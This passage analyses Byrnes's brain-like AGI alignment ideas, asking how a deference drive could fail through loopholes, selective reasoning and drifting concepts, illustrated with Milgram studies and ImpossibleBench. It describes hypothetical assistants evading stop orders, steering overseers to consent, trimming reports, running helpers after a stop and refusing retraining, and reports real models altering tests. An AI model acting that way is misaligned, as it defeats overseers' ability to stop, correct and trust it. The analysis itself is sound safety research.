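To explain how an AGI might come to take pride in the truth, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities all admire wine connoisseurs, and Approval Reward turns their approval, real and imagined, into pride. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves wine and therefore comes to admire other people who love it. They would think well of a connoisseur, so Approval Reward makes him proud to be one.

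Byrnes suspects that Bob's own pleasure in wine also contributes to the desire-first route, by spilling over into the thought of sharing it with others. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people have the same tastes. That would be a problem for the proposal, because a very intelligent AGI would presumably correct the mistake. He now leans towards thinking that the thoughts of enjoying wine and sharing it affect each other without any false belief, which would make the pride more likely to last. But he is still uncertain and considers this an important question to settle.

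In an AGI, the desire-first route would start with the dislike of confusion that Byrnes thinks underlies his own honesty. That dislike alone would not make the system safer, since understanding helps with almost any goal. Byrnes hopes it would develop into pride in honest explanation, which would provide the safety benefit.

Byrnes prefers this route because the person-first one gives designers too little control. They could choose whom the AGI admires, perhaps by using ordinary image-recognition software to pick those people out. But they couldn't choose which of those people's preferences it learned to satisfy, and it might learn only to make a good impression. They might be able to fix this by letting the AGI discover honest ways of winning approval, then stopping the relevant learning before it discovered deceptive ones, but Byrnes doubts that it would discover the honest ways first.

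### A truth-seeking AGI

Byrnes imagines giving this AGI read-only access to every book and website, so it could work out what to do about superintelligence and discuss the options with people. Curiosity would then support the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose an overseer's favourite theory is wrong, and Approval Reward gives +4 for agreeing with it and −3 for disagreeing. If pride in honesty adds −6 for agreeing and +5 for disagreeing, the totals are −2 and +2, so the AGI tells the truth. If a stronger curiosity drive doubled the pride, the totals would be −8 and +7, which favours honesty more strongly. In the stop-order example, by contrast, slightly more curiosity was enough to make the assistant disobey.

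The example still contains a clash between honesty and the desire for approval. Byrnes would keep some desire for the approval of real people, partly because the AGI is supposed to share its findings with them. He also thinks this desire has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones, such as flattery, and he expects that designers will have to balance these motives.

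A more serious objection is that the proposal avoids the clash with deference largely by giving up deference. Without a deference drive, the research assistant in the original stop order case gets +7 for carrying on and −3 for stopping. Pride in honesty might lead it to announce that it intends to carry on, but wouldn't necessarily make it stop.

Byrnes's main safeguard is that his AGI would mostly advise people. If it needed to do dangerous research to understand a threat, it could explain the need and let people decide. He thinks this makes the plan easier than building an AGI that acts alone, because the system would face fewer unfamiliar situations and people would depend less on its values being exactly right. However, an AGI that takes pride in honesty might still escape and act on its own. It could also be persuasive enough to convince people of almost anything. His pessimist replies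 that a mistake in building a deferential AGI would be just as disastrous.

Byrnes calls the plan his current favourite, but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He admits that he would never have thought of such a convoluted design if he hadn't known about humans, and that he may like it partly because it is modelled on his own temperament. His pessimist doubts that it would survive new technologies, extreme differences in power, or the AGI's ability to modify itself. Even if the AGI worked as he hopes, people might not believe its warnings, especially if the only effective response was drastic and unpopular.

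## Does a sharp conflict make the planner look for loopholes?

In a brain-like system, a loophole is a plan that the learned deference assessor passes but the overseer would object to if they understood it. The system could find one without intending to cheat, because the planner only has to keep proposing thoughts until one has positive valence. If finishing an experiment is attractive and defying the overseer is not, the planner will tend to settle on a plan that finishes the experiment and doesn't seem like defiance. That plan might be a loophole or a compromise the overseer would welcome, and the two will differ in valence only if the deference assessor scores them differently.

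The research assistant from the earlier examples was in this position when its overseer ordered it to stop a run. Neither carrying on (Plan A, at −1) nor stopping to wait for review (Plan B, at 0) had positive valence, so the planner kept looking for other plans. If the deference drive had been 50% stronger, Plan B would have had a valence of +1.5, and the assistant might have stopped the run without considering other plans. A sharp conflict is risky partly because it makes the planner search for longer.

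### Two loopholes and a stronger drive

Suppose the planner comes up with two more plans. Under Plan C, the assistant launches a new run that the order didn't literally cover. This is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Under Plan D, the assistant asks for permission to continue but words the request to get a yes, perhaps by stressing what would be lost by stopping and leaving out a result that would worry the overseer. In this table, "true deference" is the score an assessor would give if it understood the plan as well as a fully informed overseer.

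| Plan | Assessed deference | True deference | Rival drives | Total as assessed | Total if assessed accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: launch an uncovered run | −1 | −6 | +5 | 4 | −1 |
| D: steer the overseer to a yes | +2 | −5 | +5 | 7 | 0 |

If the assessor were accurate, Plan C would be no better than open defiance, and Plan D would be no better than stopping. Their whole advantage comes from the assessor's mistakes. Both mistakes are plausible because the assessor learned from events such as ignored stop commands and expressions of approval. Plan C has little in common with an ignored command, and Plan D ends with the overseer really saying yes.

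A designer might respond by strengthening the deference drive. If every deference score is multiplied by k and the rival scores stay the same, the totals are 7 − 8k for carrying on, 5 − k for Plan C, 2k + 5 for Plan D and 3k − 3 for obeying.

| Strength of deference (k) | Carry on | Plan C | Plan D | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 | −2.7 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | −17 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
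| 9 | −65 | −4 | 23 | 24 |

Obeying beats open defiance once k passes about 0.9, but it beats Plan C only above 2 and Plan D only above 8. As the designer turns up the drive, open defiance disappears first and steered consent last. Over most of that range the results would look encouraging, because the assistant would never ignore an order and would often ask for permission.

Strengthening the deference drive does little to rule out Plan D because the drive rewards that plan too. If a loophole earns +5 from the rival drives and the assessor gives it a deference score of d, obeying wins only when the drive's strength, k, exceeds 8/(3 − d). At a score of 2.5, k must exceed 16. At 3, the score for honest obedience, no strength would be enough. These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but among loopholes with equal rival rewards, the more obedient a plan seems, the harder it is to rule out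 by strengthening the drive.

Better assessment would help much more. With the true deference scores, obeying would beat Plan D as soon as k rose above 1.

### How a search picks out mistakes

This example uses large assessor errors for convenience. A planner could still encounter errors this large with an assessor that is right on average, because the planner acts on the plans that score best.

Suppose every way of continuing the experiment has a true deference score of −6 and earns +5 from the rival drives. Suppose also that the assessor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring plan is the one with the most favourable error, and that error grows with the number of plans.

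| Plans considered | Average largest error, in standard deviations | In points | Total for the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Plan C's five-point error is about what the best of 100 plans would have. At two plans a second, the assistant could consider 1,000 plans in just over eight minutes.

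The planner might not need to search for nearly so long if it accepts the first plan with a positive total. In a sharp conflict, the true total is already so close to zero that an error of one point is enough. About 31 per cent of plans would have such an error, so the planner would find an acceptable loophole on about the third try, on average. If deference were three times as strong and the errors tripled too, only about one plan in 66 would pass.

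Several things could weaken this effect. The largest error grows slowly with the number of plans considered. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 of a standard deviation. Halving the size of the errors would roughly cancel a hundredfold increase in the number of plans. A planner that usually considers only a few plans would also have fewer chances to find a large error.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, either. If the 1,000 plans were ten ideas in different words, and the assessor made the same error about every version of an idea, the largest error would average about 1.5 standard deviations, not 3.2. But shared errors can also make loopholes easier to find. Plan D's error is seven points, or 3.5 standard deviations, and an error that large would occur by chance in only about one plan in 4,300. More likely, the assessor has learned to treat any yes from the overseer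 as a sign of obedience. It would then misjudge every plan that obtains a yes, so the planner would hardly have to search for a loophole.

A designer might also have the assessor mark down plans that are unlike anything it has learned from. A five-point penalty for unfamiliarity would bring Plan C's total down to −1. However, research involves many unfamiliar plans, so the same penalty would block useful work, and a curiosity drive would reward some of the novelty the assessor penalises. Plan D might not be penalised, since asking permission is familiar.

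Even a long record of obedience might not show that the planner has stopped looking for loopholes. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that fear of getting caught is very different from niceness, because a ruthless AGI with that fear would simply wait until it had a really good plan. An assistant that deferred out of such fear could obey for months while its planner occasionally returned to the forbidden experiment, each time with another chance to find a plan that seemed safe.

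### What Milgram's participants did

People have conflicting innate rewards too, and psychologists have set some of them against each other. In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers at Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to test a "learner" on word pairs and give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he complained, screamed and eventually fell silent.

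Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, reports that 25 of the first 40 volunteers went up to the maximum voltage. When he let other volunteers choose the voltage, they averaged less than 60 volts, below the level at which the learner first grunted. Most people evidently preferred not to hurt the learner, so the orders put them in conflict.

Changing either side of the conflict affected how many volunteers obeyed fully. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, reports that 40 per cent of volunteers delivered the highest shock when the learner was in the same room, and 30 per cent did when their hand was touching the learner's. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, 23 per cent did.

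Many volunteers who obeyed also looked for ways to obey less. Milgram describes people who encouraged the learner, touched the switches gingerly or gave the briefest shock they could, and he observes that they found this easier than defying the experimenter. One volunteer, a social worker, asked whether he had to follow the instructions literally, and carried on when told that he did.

The clearest loopholes appeared when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. *Some Conditions of Obedience and Disobedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1965) reports that several volunteers then gave weaker shocks than he required and never told him. Some assured him that they were raising the voltage while they repeatedly used the lowest switch. This satisfied both sides of the conflict, because the volunteers sounded obedient to the experimenter and spared the learner stronger shocks.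 It was humane because the order was cruel, but the same behaviour in the research assistant would defeat the purpose of a reasonable order.

The volunteers may have cared more about how they looked than about deferring. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) cite other psychologists' proposal that people follow a norm against suddenly and openly defying authority because their peers would dislike them for it. In Byrnes's terms, this would be Approval Reward. Such a drive penalises visible refusal but has much less effect on quiet deviation, so it would leave more room for loopholes than a drive that also responded to hidden disobedience.

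Putting more pressure on the volunteers did not reliably make them obey. The commentator Robbins notes in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that everyone who was told they had no choice then stopped. One of them, a medical technician in Milgram's account, replied that she was there of her own free will. However, the experimenter used this line only on people who had already resisted milder prompts, so their earlier resistance may explain why it failed. Giving a more forceful order also differs from increasing k in the worked example, because it does not necessarily make the listener care more about obeying.

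### New analysis of the recordings

*Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) describes a study of recordings of 117 participants, which found that both those who obeyed the experimenter and those who defied him had tried to resist. Counting only the participants who reached 450 volts therefore misses much of the conflict.

A later study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy measured how closely participants followed the rest of the procedure. Each shock was part of a five-step sequence that included reading out the question, announcing the voltage and giving the correct answer (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*). The researchers checked these steps in 136 recordings. None of the fully obedient participants followed the whole procedure throughout. On average, they broke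 at least one rule in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, while participants who later quit did so in 30.6 per cent of the sequences before their refusal.

These figures fit the idea that small violations can replace open refusal, but they are weak evidence for it. Violations were uncommon early and rose sharply as the learner's protests grew. People who quit went through fewer of the later sequences, so timing may explain part of the difference between the groups.

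Much of the rule-breaking also didn't help the learner. The most common violation among obedient participants was to read the next question while he was screaming, which practically guaranteed another wrong answer and another shock. If they had a motive, it was probably to get the session over with. Petrova reports that the recordings can't show whether the cause was stress, forgetfulness or a deliberate way of coping. She adds that the experimenter seldom corrected the violations, so participants had little reason to think he objected.

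Some participants may have felt less conflict than Milgram assumed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed that the shocks hurt gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. Someone who suspected that the learner was acting could break the rules out of boredom.

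Milgram also ran a variation in which the volunteer only read out the test while somebody else gave the shocks. He reports that 37 of 40 people continued to the highest level, and that they excused themselves by blaming the person at the switch. An aversion to causing harm seems to have restrained them less when the harm was indirect. A deference assessor could have the same weakness. It might react strongly against continuing a forbidden run but only weakly against giving another system the instructions for it.

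This research is most useful as evidence that a brain-like learner can deceive an authority instead of openly refusing. Some people do this, and if Byrnes is right about the brain, people learn by roughly the method such a learner would use. The experiments can't show how often an engineered deference drive would lead to the same behavior, because the volunteers dealt with a stranger for about an hour, while an AI might work for the same overseer for years and consider many more plans.

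### Choosing not to find out

People can also avoid a conflict by not learning that it exists. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In the basic version of their experiment, one person chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the fair split.

In another version, the person choosing still knew that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but not which option was better for the stranger. Half the time the amounts were the same as in the basic version, and half the time the stranger's amounts were swapped, so the $6 option was better for both people. Anyone could find out which case they were in by clicking a button for free, but about 44 per cent chose not to. When the amounts were the same as in the basic version, little more than a third of people chose the fair split.

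Plan C works similarly, because it depends on the assistant not asking whether the order covers the new run. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the overseer would say yes, in which case it would stop, for a total of 0. If the overseer said no, the run would be worth +5. Asking is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, while going ahead without asking is worth 4. The assistant doesn't need to lie, and its deference assessor never has to consider an explicit refusal.

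A direct reward for asking would reduce this advantage. If asking earned +3, as in the earlier example about requests for permission, it would be worth 4 on average, the same as not asking.

The experiment shows that people who act fairly when they know the facts may not want to know them. But it tested fairness to a stranger, and some participants may have skipped the button because they didn't care or didn't bother. It also gave people an obvious way to stay ignorant. A brain-like planner would have to find its own way, although dropping the thought of asking might be enough.

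### Language models under conflicting instructions

Researchers can test the same problem in language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks in which the written instructions contradicted the automatic tests. In one example, the instructions implied that the correct answer was 2, but a test accepted only 3. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so the paper calls the share of passes the cheating rate.

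The study tested eight leading models of the time. On realistic tasks involving large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of cases when one expected answer was wrong, and in 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer versions of Anthropic's Claude cheated less than an older one.

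The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems with contradictory tests. Under the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest version told them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code to pass it. This reduced GPT-5's rate to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

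Stricter wording did much less in the realistic projects, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. Testing GPT-5 only on the short problems would have made the wording look like a nearly complete solution.

Some of the cheating under loose instructions may have been an honest attempt to resolve a contradiction. The loosest instructions told the models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but doing both was impossible. This explanation is much weaker for the strictest instructions, which included what to do when the tests conflicted with the specification.

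Every version prohibited changing the tests. When Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated in the realistic projects with contradictory tests, they mostly changed the tests anyway. GPT-5 and o3 often passed without changing the tests, which followed the wording of the prohibition but not its purpose. When Zhong and colleagues prevented changes to the tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, but this did not stop other forms of cheating. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

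Letting a model submit several times, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate in realistic projects from 33 to 38 per cent. The increase fits the argument about search, but it is small. The model also learns from the feedback that honest methods have failed, so the number of attempts may not be the only cause.

Letting the models flag a faulty task for a human had a larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate on the realistic projects fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The result fits the idea that a planner is less likely to reach a loophole if it finds an acceptable honest plan first. However, a run ended as soon as a model raised the flag, which also removed any later chance to cheat.

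The researchers also asked language models to spot cheating in records of the runs. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent in the realistic projects. A deference assessor might have similar trouble with complicated plans, even though it would have access to the system's thoughts as well as its actions.

ImpossibleBench shows that a capable system can understand an instruction and still violate it to meet another objective. But the models had no innate deference drive, and they didn't learn from rewards as they worked. Training may have given them something like an achievement motive for passing tests, but the experiment did not measure their motives. The violation rates also varied widely between models and tasks, so it would be unwise to apply any of them to a brain-like learner.

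Later models may behave differently. In a 2026 safety overview, OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 Astra model is better than the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

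## Does the learner change what deference means to it?

A system can reinterpret deference, so that acts which once felt like defiance no longer do. This differs from finding a loophole, where its idea of deference stays the same but the deference assessor misjudges a particular plan, as it did with Plan C, the run that the stop order didn't literally cover. If the research assistant later comes to believe that any run the overseer hasn't named is permitted, the assessor will approve a whole class of plans, and the planner will hardly have to search for one. Asking the assistant whether it is deferring wouldn't reveal the change, since it could sincerely answer yes.

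Byrnes thinks a system wouldn't redefine its values on purpose, for the same reason that Sally wouldn't fool herself about the rainforest. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), he says that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he wouldn't make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling. A commenter replied that "humans fail at this all the time". Byrnes's argument also applies only to changes that the system foresees and evaluates. His other work suggests three ways the meaning of deference could change without such a decision. They rest on his theory and on everyday observations of people, and applying them to deference is mostly inference.

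### Appearance before substance

Byrnes's suspicion that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty also appears in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), which compares two rules, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both rules require a model of what the other person believes, but Byrnes is fairly sure that the system would learn the second first, because it is tied directly to the other person's annoyance.

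Seeming to defer has the same advantage over actually deferring. Suppose the assistant learns from 100 orders, and the overseer judges its response to each one by how things look.

| What the assistant did | Times | Overseer's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed and looked obedient | 80 | Approval |
| Obeyed but looked disobedient | 10 | Disapproval |
| Disobeyed but looked obedient | 10 | Approval |

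A learner that predicts approval from appearances is right all 100 times, while one that predicts it from actual obedience is right 80 times. The overseer could improve the lesson by checking the logs before reacting. If the logs missed nothing, obedience would then predict approval perfectly, but so would "nothing bad turns up in the logs". The two predictions would differ only when the logs missed something, and the overseer's reaction would then reinforce the prediction based on the logs, not the one based on obedience.

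A standard remedy in machine learning is to stop training early, on the theory that a learner finds the simple, true pattern first and starts fitting quirks of the data later. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has described a hopeful version of this theory for AI, in which human values are a simpler concept than the details of how people collected the training data. If Byrnes is right about the order of learning, stopping early would preserve the wrong concept.

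If an assistant learns to treat seeming obedient as deference, the mistake might make little difference at first. A young assistant is bad at managing impressions, so it can rarely seem obedient without obeying. As it gets better at this, it can more often seem obedient while disobeying, and its learned concept still counts that as deference. The overseer would say that deference had changed its meaning for the assistant, although the assistant was still following the cue it had learned at the start.

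Looking inside the system might not show which concept of deference it has. *Plan for mediocre alignment* discusses finding the part of an AGI's world-model that represents "human flourishing" and making it strongly attractive, then raises the question of how anyone would know they hadn't instead found the part that represents "person saying the words 'human flourishing'". Someone looking for the part that represents "the overseer is in charge" could make the same mistake.

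### Keep training or stop

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning that continue throughout a brain-like system's life. One changes only its beliefs, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the other changes its desires, as when someone tries a new activity and enjoys it. Byrnes calls the second process sculpting. Over-sculpted desires fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its errors, and the system learns to exploit those errors. Under-sculpted desires stop changing too early and generalize badly to situations that training didn't cover.

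*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction is the immediate feeling that something is good, bad, honest or dishonest. If the designers keep training these reactions, the system will eventually reach situations where the training signal no longer matches what they intended. If they stop, the system's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its earlier training will no longer mean what it did.

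Under the first option, the assistant writes a report after each run, and its deference drive gives it 5 points whenever the overseer thanks it. The overseer gives thanks for 60 per cent of complete reports, which include every awkward anomaly, so their learned value settles around 3. Now and then the assistant leaves out an anomaly to save space, and the overseer, who has less to worry about, gives thanks 90 per cent of the time. The learned value of a trimmed report therefore moves towards 4.5. If it starts at zero and each trimmed report moves it a tenth of the remaining way, it overtakes the value of a complete report after 11 trimmed ones, and leaving things out then feels more deferential to the assistant than telling the overseer everything.

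Suppose the designer stops training the deference assessor before that happens, while it gives +3 to the thought "I have stopped". The assistant is still a single program, so when it stops, the experiment stops. Later it learns to hand out work to a dozen helper programs, and in its world-model "I" comes to mean the program that coordinates them. When the overseer says stop, the coordinator halts but the helpers carry on. The thought "I have stopped" still earns +3, and it is true given what the assistant now means by "I". If the designer had kept training the assessor, one complaint from the overseer would have started to correct it.

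### When the old concept no longer fits

Even without a change like this, new situations can bring parts of a concept into conflict. Byrnes's example for corrigibility is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person would think about such a case for longer, consult their social instincts repeatedly, and develop a feeling about it. An AGI with a fixed concept and no such instincts might form a preference almost at random. It might also dislike every option and do nothing, or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones, which would start out neutral, leaving it indifferent to the matter.

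Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because words such as "helpfulness" and "flourishing" partly just mean "good". People decide whether a strange new scenario counts as flourishing by considering how they feel about it, so the concept always seems to extend sensibly to new cases. An AGI that had learned the word without those feelings could make mistakes that people would find obvious.

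Deference may be especially vulnerable because it depends on ideas about whose decision something was. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that people intuitively treat a person's will as an uncaused starting point. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated him. This picture works well enough in daily life, but Byrnes considers it false, and it becomes harder to apply as one gets better at predicting people.

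A very capable assistant would see that everything its overseer decides has earlier causes, including what the assistant itself has said. "Leave the decision to the overseer" might then no longer have a definite meaning. The assistant would still respect the overseer's choices, but it could no longer distinguish them from choices it had produced itself. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when it seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad. If an AGI learned to use the words in the same way, whatever made persuasion attractive to it would also make that persuasion look like counsel.

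Researchers disagree about how bad such failures would be. Some expect an AGI with badly extended concepts to scheme and wipe people out, while others expect it to go wrong gradually or produce a future that is merely worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

### Training only when it counts

The designer can train the assessor at some times and not at others, rather than constantly or never again. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that human compassion works partly this way. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever affect anyone on Earth, and save 100,000 people from contracting HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse until, on the tenth day, the button would destroy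 a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although nobody would ever know.

By contrast, an AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour might get away with a few small violations, learn that it benefits from undetected violations, and move on to larger ones. Byrnes explains the difference by saying that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which updates only when a face, a voice or a touch shows that somebody is really there. The rest of the time the detector still works but doesn't learn, so people don't unlearn compassion from occasions when the person they could harm is absent.

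A deference assessor could similarly learn only during full reviews, when the overseer had checked everything, and stay fixed in between. The assistant would then learn nothing from hasty thanks for a trimmed report. This wouldn't solve the problem of the helper programs if the assistant acquired them between reviews, but the next review could correct it.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) corrects part of this account. Byrnes writes that he had mistakenly come to associate pausing these updates with kindness. Pausing by itself produces things like phobias and aversion to risk. His reward protects the aliens in the story because it responds to his belief about whether they are happy. This matters for deference because an assessor that stopped learning after a few harsh corrections might just leave the assistant with a dread of being corrected. The assistant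 could relieve that dread by arranging its work so that the overseer rarely looked. A fear of spiders can survive thousands of harmless encounters because expecting alarm sets off real alarm, and a dread of review might last just as long.

Selective training can help only if the reward already responds to the right thing, such as the assistant's belief about whether its overseer is really in control. One reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that the terms "over-" and "under-sculpting" suggest a middle point that avoids both problems, when a system can have both at once. For example, the assistant could learn to trim its reports while still thinking that stopping the coordinator was enough.

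### "The overseer would surely agree"

The third mechanism starts with how desires affect beliefs. In Byrnes's model, desires influence where people look, what they read and whom they talk to, and so they can skew the evidence that the world-model learns from. But wanting something to be true doesn't directly make a person believe it, because the world-model learns by correcting its predictions. Someone who hopes to find their wallet full of cash still sees that it is empty when they open it.

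They also affect which possibilities a person explores. Someone trying to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut will be open" in mind while they search for a method, and its appeal keeps them going. An engineer looking for flaws in their own design has to keep the thought "and then it will fail" in mind. This makes every step of the search a little unpleasant, so they are likely to give up early. Organisations avoid this problem by appointing a separate "red team", whose members want to find the flaw.

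An assistant that wants to carry on finds it more pleasant to think that the overseer would agree than that they would object. Suppose it has ten relevant old messages, four suggesting that the overseer would agree and six that they would object. The odds of agreement start even, and each favourable message doubles them while each unfavourable one halves them. Reading all ten would bring the odds to four to one against, a 20 per cent chance of agreement. If the assistant reads all four favourable messages but only two of the others before its attention moves elsewhere, the odds are four to one in favour, or 80 per cent.

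If carrying on earns 5 points from the rival drives, and the deference penalty is 8 points multiplied by the chance of an objection, the plan would total −1.4 after a fair reading, which puts that chance at 80%, and +3.4 after the selective one, which puts it at 20%. The people in the fairness experiment who chose not to click a button stayed ignorant of the stranger's payoff, whereas the assistant ends up with a confident opinion and can cite real messages to support it.

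So far only the assistant's belief about the overseer has changed. The meaning of deference changes too if the assistant understands it as doing what the overseer would want. Each time the assistant acts on a guess and discovers something, the reward also makes acting on the overseer's likely wishes more attractive. After enough of these rewards, guessing may feel like the normal way to defer, and waiting for an actual answer may feel like a formality.

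A commenter argued to Byrnes that an AI wouldn't necessarily have this bias. Humans can't easily imagine a failure without feeling some of the discomfort of a real one, but an AI's assessors might account for context and not penalize looking for flaws. Byrnes didn't rule this out, but he guessed, with low confidence, that it wouldn't work. He doubted that the source code could cleanly separate thinking about what might go wrong from planning what to do, since a thinker often mixes the two and may need to. An agent also has to decide how much time to spend on each, which means comparing them on a single scale.

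Byrnes would rely on learned habits instead, much as a person might read a book on clear thinking and get used to questioning their own plans. He considers that good enough, though imperfect. Another commenter proposed rewarding an AI for accurate forecasts, and Byrnes liked the idea as one motive among several. The assistant could predict the overseer's answer before each request and lose points equal to the squared error. If the overseer agrees 20 per cent of the time, the assistant would lose an average of 0.52 points by forecasting 80 per cent, but only 0.16 by honestly forecasting 20 per cent. However, the designer can score a forecast only if the assistant then makes the request, and the more certain the assistant is of the answer, the less reason it has to ask.

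Byrnes notes one exception to the general pattern. Parents whose child is late home may imagine a series of disasters, although they don't want any of them to be true. He thinks anxiety forces their attention to stay on these possibilities. A slight worry about misreading the overseer might therefore make the assistant check more carefully, but a strong worry could turn into the dread of review described above.

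### How far the human and chatbot examples reach

People can change whom their social feelings cover. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees bees as little machines but starts to care about them after reading an article or seeing friends come to care. People can also stop caring. He thinks they constantly make small, unnoticed choices about whether to empathise with someone, based partly on which option feels better. The assistant's idea of its overseer could shift in a similar way. If the official overseer keeps refusing and an outside scientist keeps encouraging the work, the assistant might come to think that it really answers to the scientist, or to humanity in general.

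A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* wrote that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day. If so, having the victim present isn't enough to teach compassion, and a reviewer's presence might not be enough to stop a learner from changing what deference means to it. Byrnes replied that indifference needs no special explanation, and that he uses human kindness only to show that such a motive is possible. That is a fair answer for his purposes, but a designer would also need to know how often such a motive fails.

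According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who act against an attitude feel uncomfortable, and may relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude to match what they did. Byrnes's model could produce the same result. If the assistant has ignored an order, the thought "I defied the overseer" has a more negative valence than "the order wasn't meant for cases like this", so the planner will tend to keep the second thought. The assistant would then have a looser idea of what an order covers the next time it violates one.

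A language model that keeps its concept of "helpful" in new situations is weak evidence that a brain-like system would keep its concept of "deferential". The same commenter observed that Anthropic's Claude Opus can reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it picked up in training, and saw no reason why an AGI couldn't do the same. Byrnes thinks the cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He also attributes the good behaviour of today's models mainly to their imitation of human text, and a brain-like system wouldn't learn its values that way.

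### A motive that protects its own meaning

Some preferences give an agent no reason to prevent their removal. Another commenter on the 2025 essay imagined having to walk to work through a passage that smells terrible. Someone who merely dislikes the smell will happily wear a mask. Similarly, if a deference drive only made defiance feel bad, the assistant would have no objection to a change that stopped the feeling. To resist reinterpreting deference, the assistant would have to care whether it was still deferring in the original sense.

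In the earlier example of an assistant deciding whether to retrain itself, a 12-point penalty on the thought "I am making myself less willing to defer" outweighed a gain of 10. Reinterpretation is harder to catch, because "I now see that this was always allowed" doesn't sound like a loss of willingness. A designer might keep a file of old cases with the overseer's verdicts and have the assistant judge them again every month. If it now approved of acts the overseer had condemned, it would have to report the difference. This check would probably catch the trimmed reports but miss the helper programs, since none of the old cases would include any.

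However, a concept that resists change also resists correction. Suppose the overseer discovers that the assistant has learned only to seem deferential, and orders it to accept retraining. Leaving the other drives aside, obeying gives the assistant +3, but it sees the retraining as a loss of what it calls deference, which carries a penalty of 12. The total of −9 is worse than the −8 for open defiance, so it refuses. It would accept if the penalty were below 11, but the penalty must also be above 10 to stop the assistant from retraining itself. If the gain from retraining itself rose to 12, no single penalty could both prevent that and leave the assistant willing to accept the overseer's retraining.

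Harms's hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help people repair it therefore depends on what its mistaken concept leads it to protect. Byrnes says that whether an AGI's resistance to changes in its desires is good depends on whether those desires are good. He avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. An assistant with a faulty idea of deference could likewise refuse correction because it doesn't want its desires to change.

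The designer could exempt changes the overseer ordered, so that the penalty applied only to drift. But the assistant might have talked the overseer into giving the order, and the exemption would then depend on the distinction between advice and manipulation, one of those most likely to blur. As a stopgap, Harms has suggested penalising an AI for changing people's values, whether for better or worse. Byrnes objected that even telling someone a fact can change what they want, though he later said he might have overstated the problem.

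Byrnes describes a similar choice for values in general. If designers leave an AGI's values open to change, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding, but fixing its values rules out moral growth and makes the AGI brittle. He reports repeatedly rejecting one plan because of the first problem and the next because of the second. He now leans towards leaving values open, partly because humanity already lives with values that can change. People often welcome changes in their own desires and call it growing wiser, although, as he acknowledges, a cynic would say that they are judging the change by the values the change gave them.

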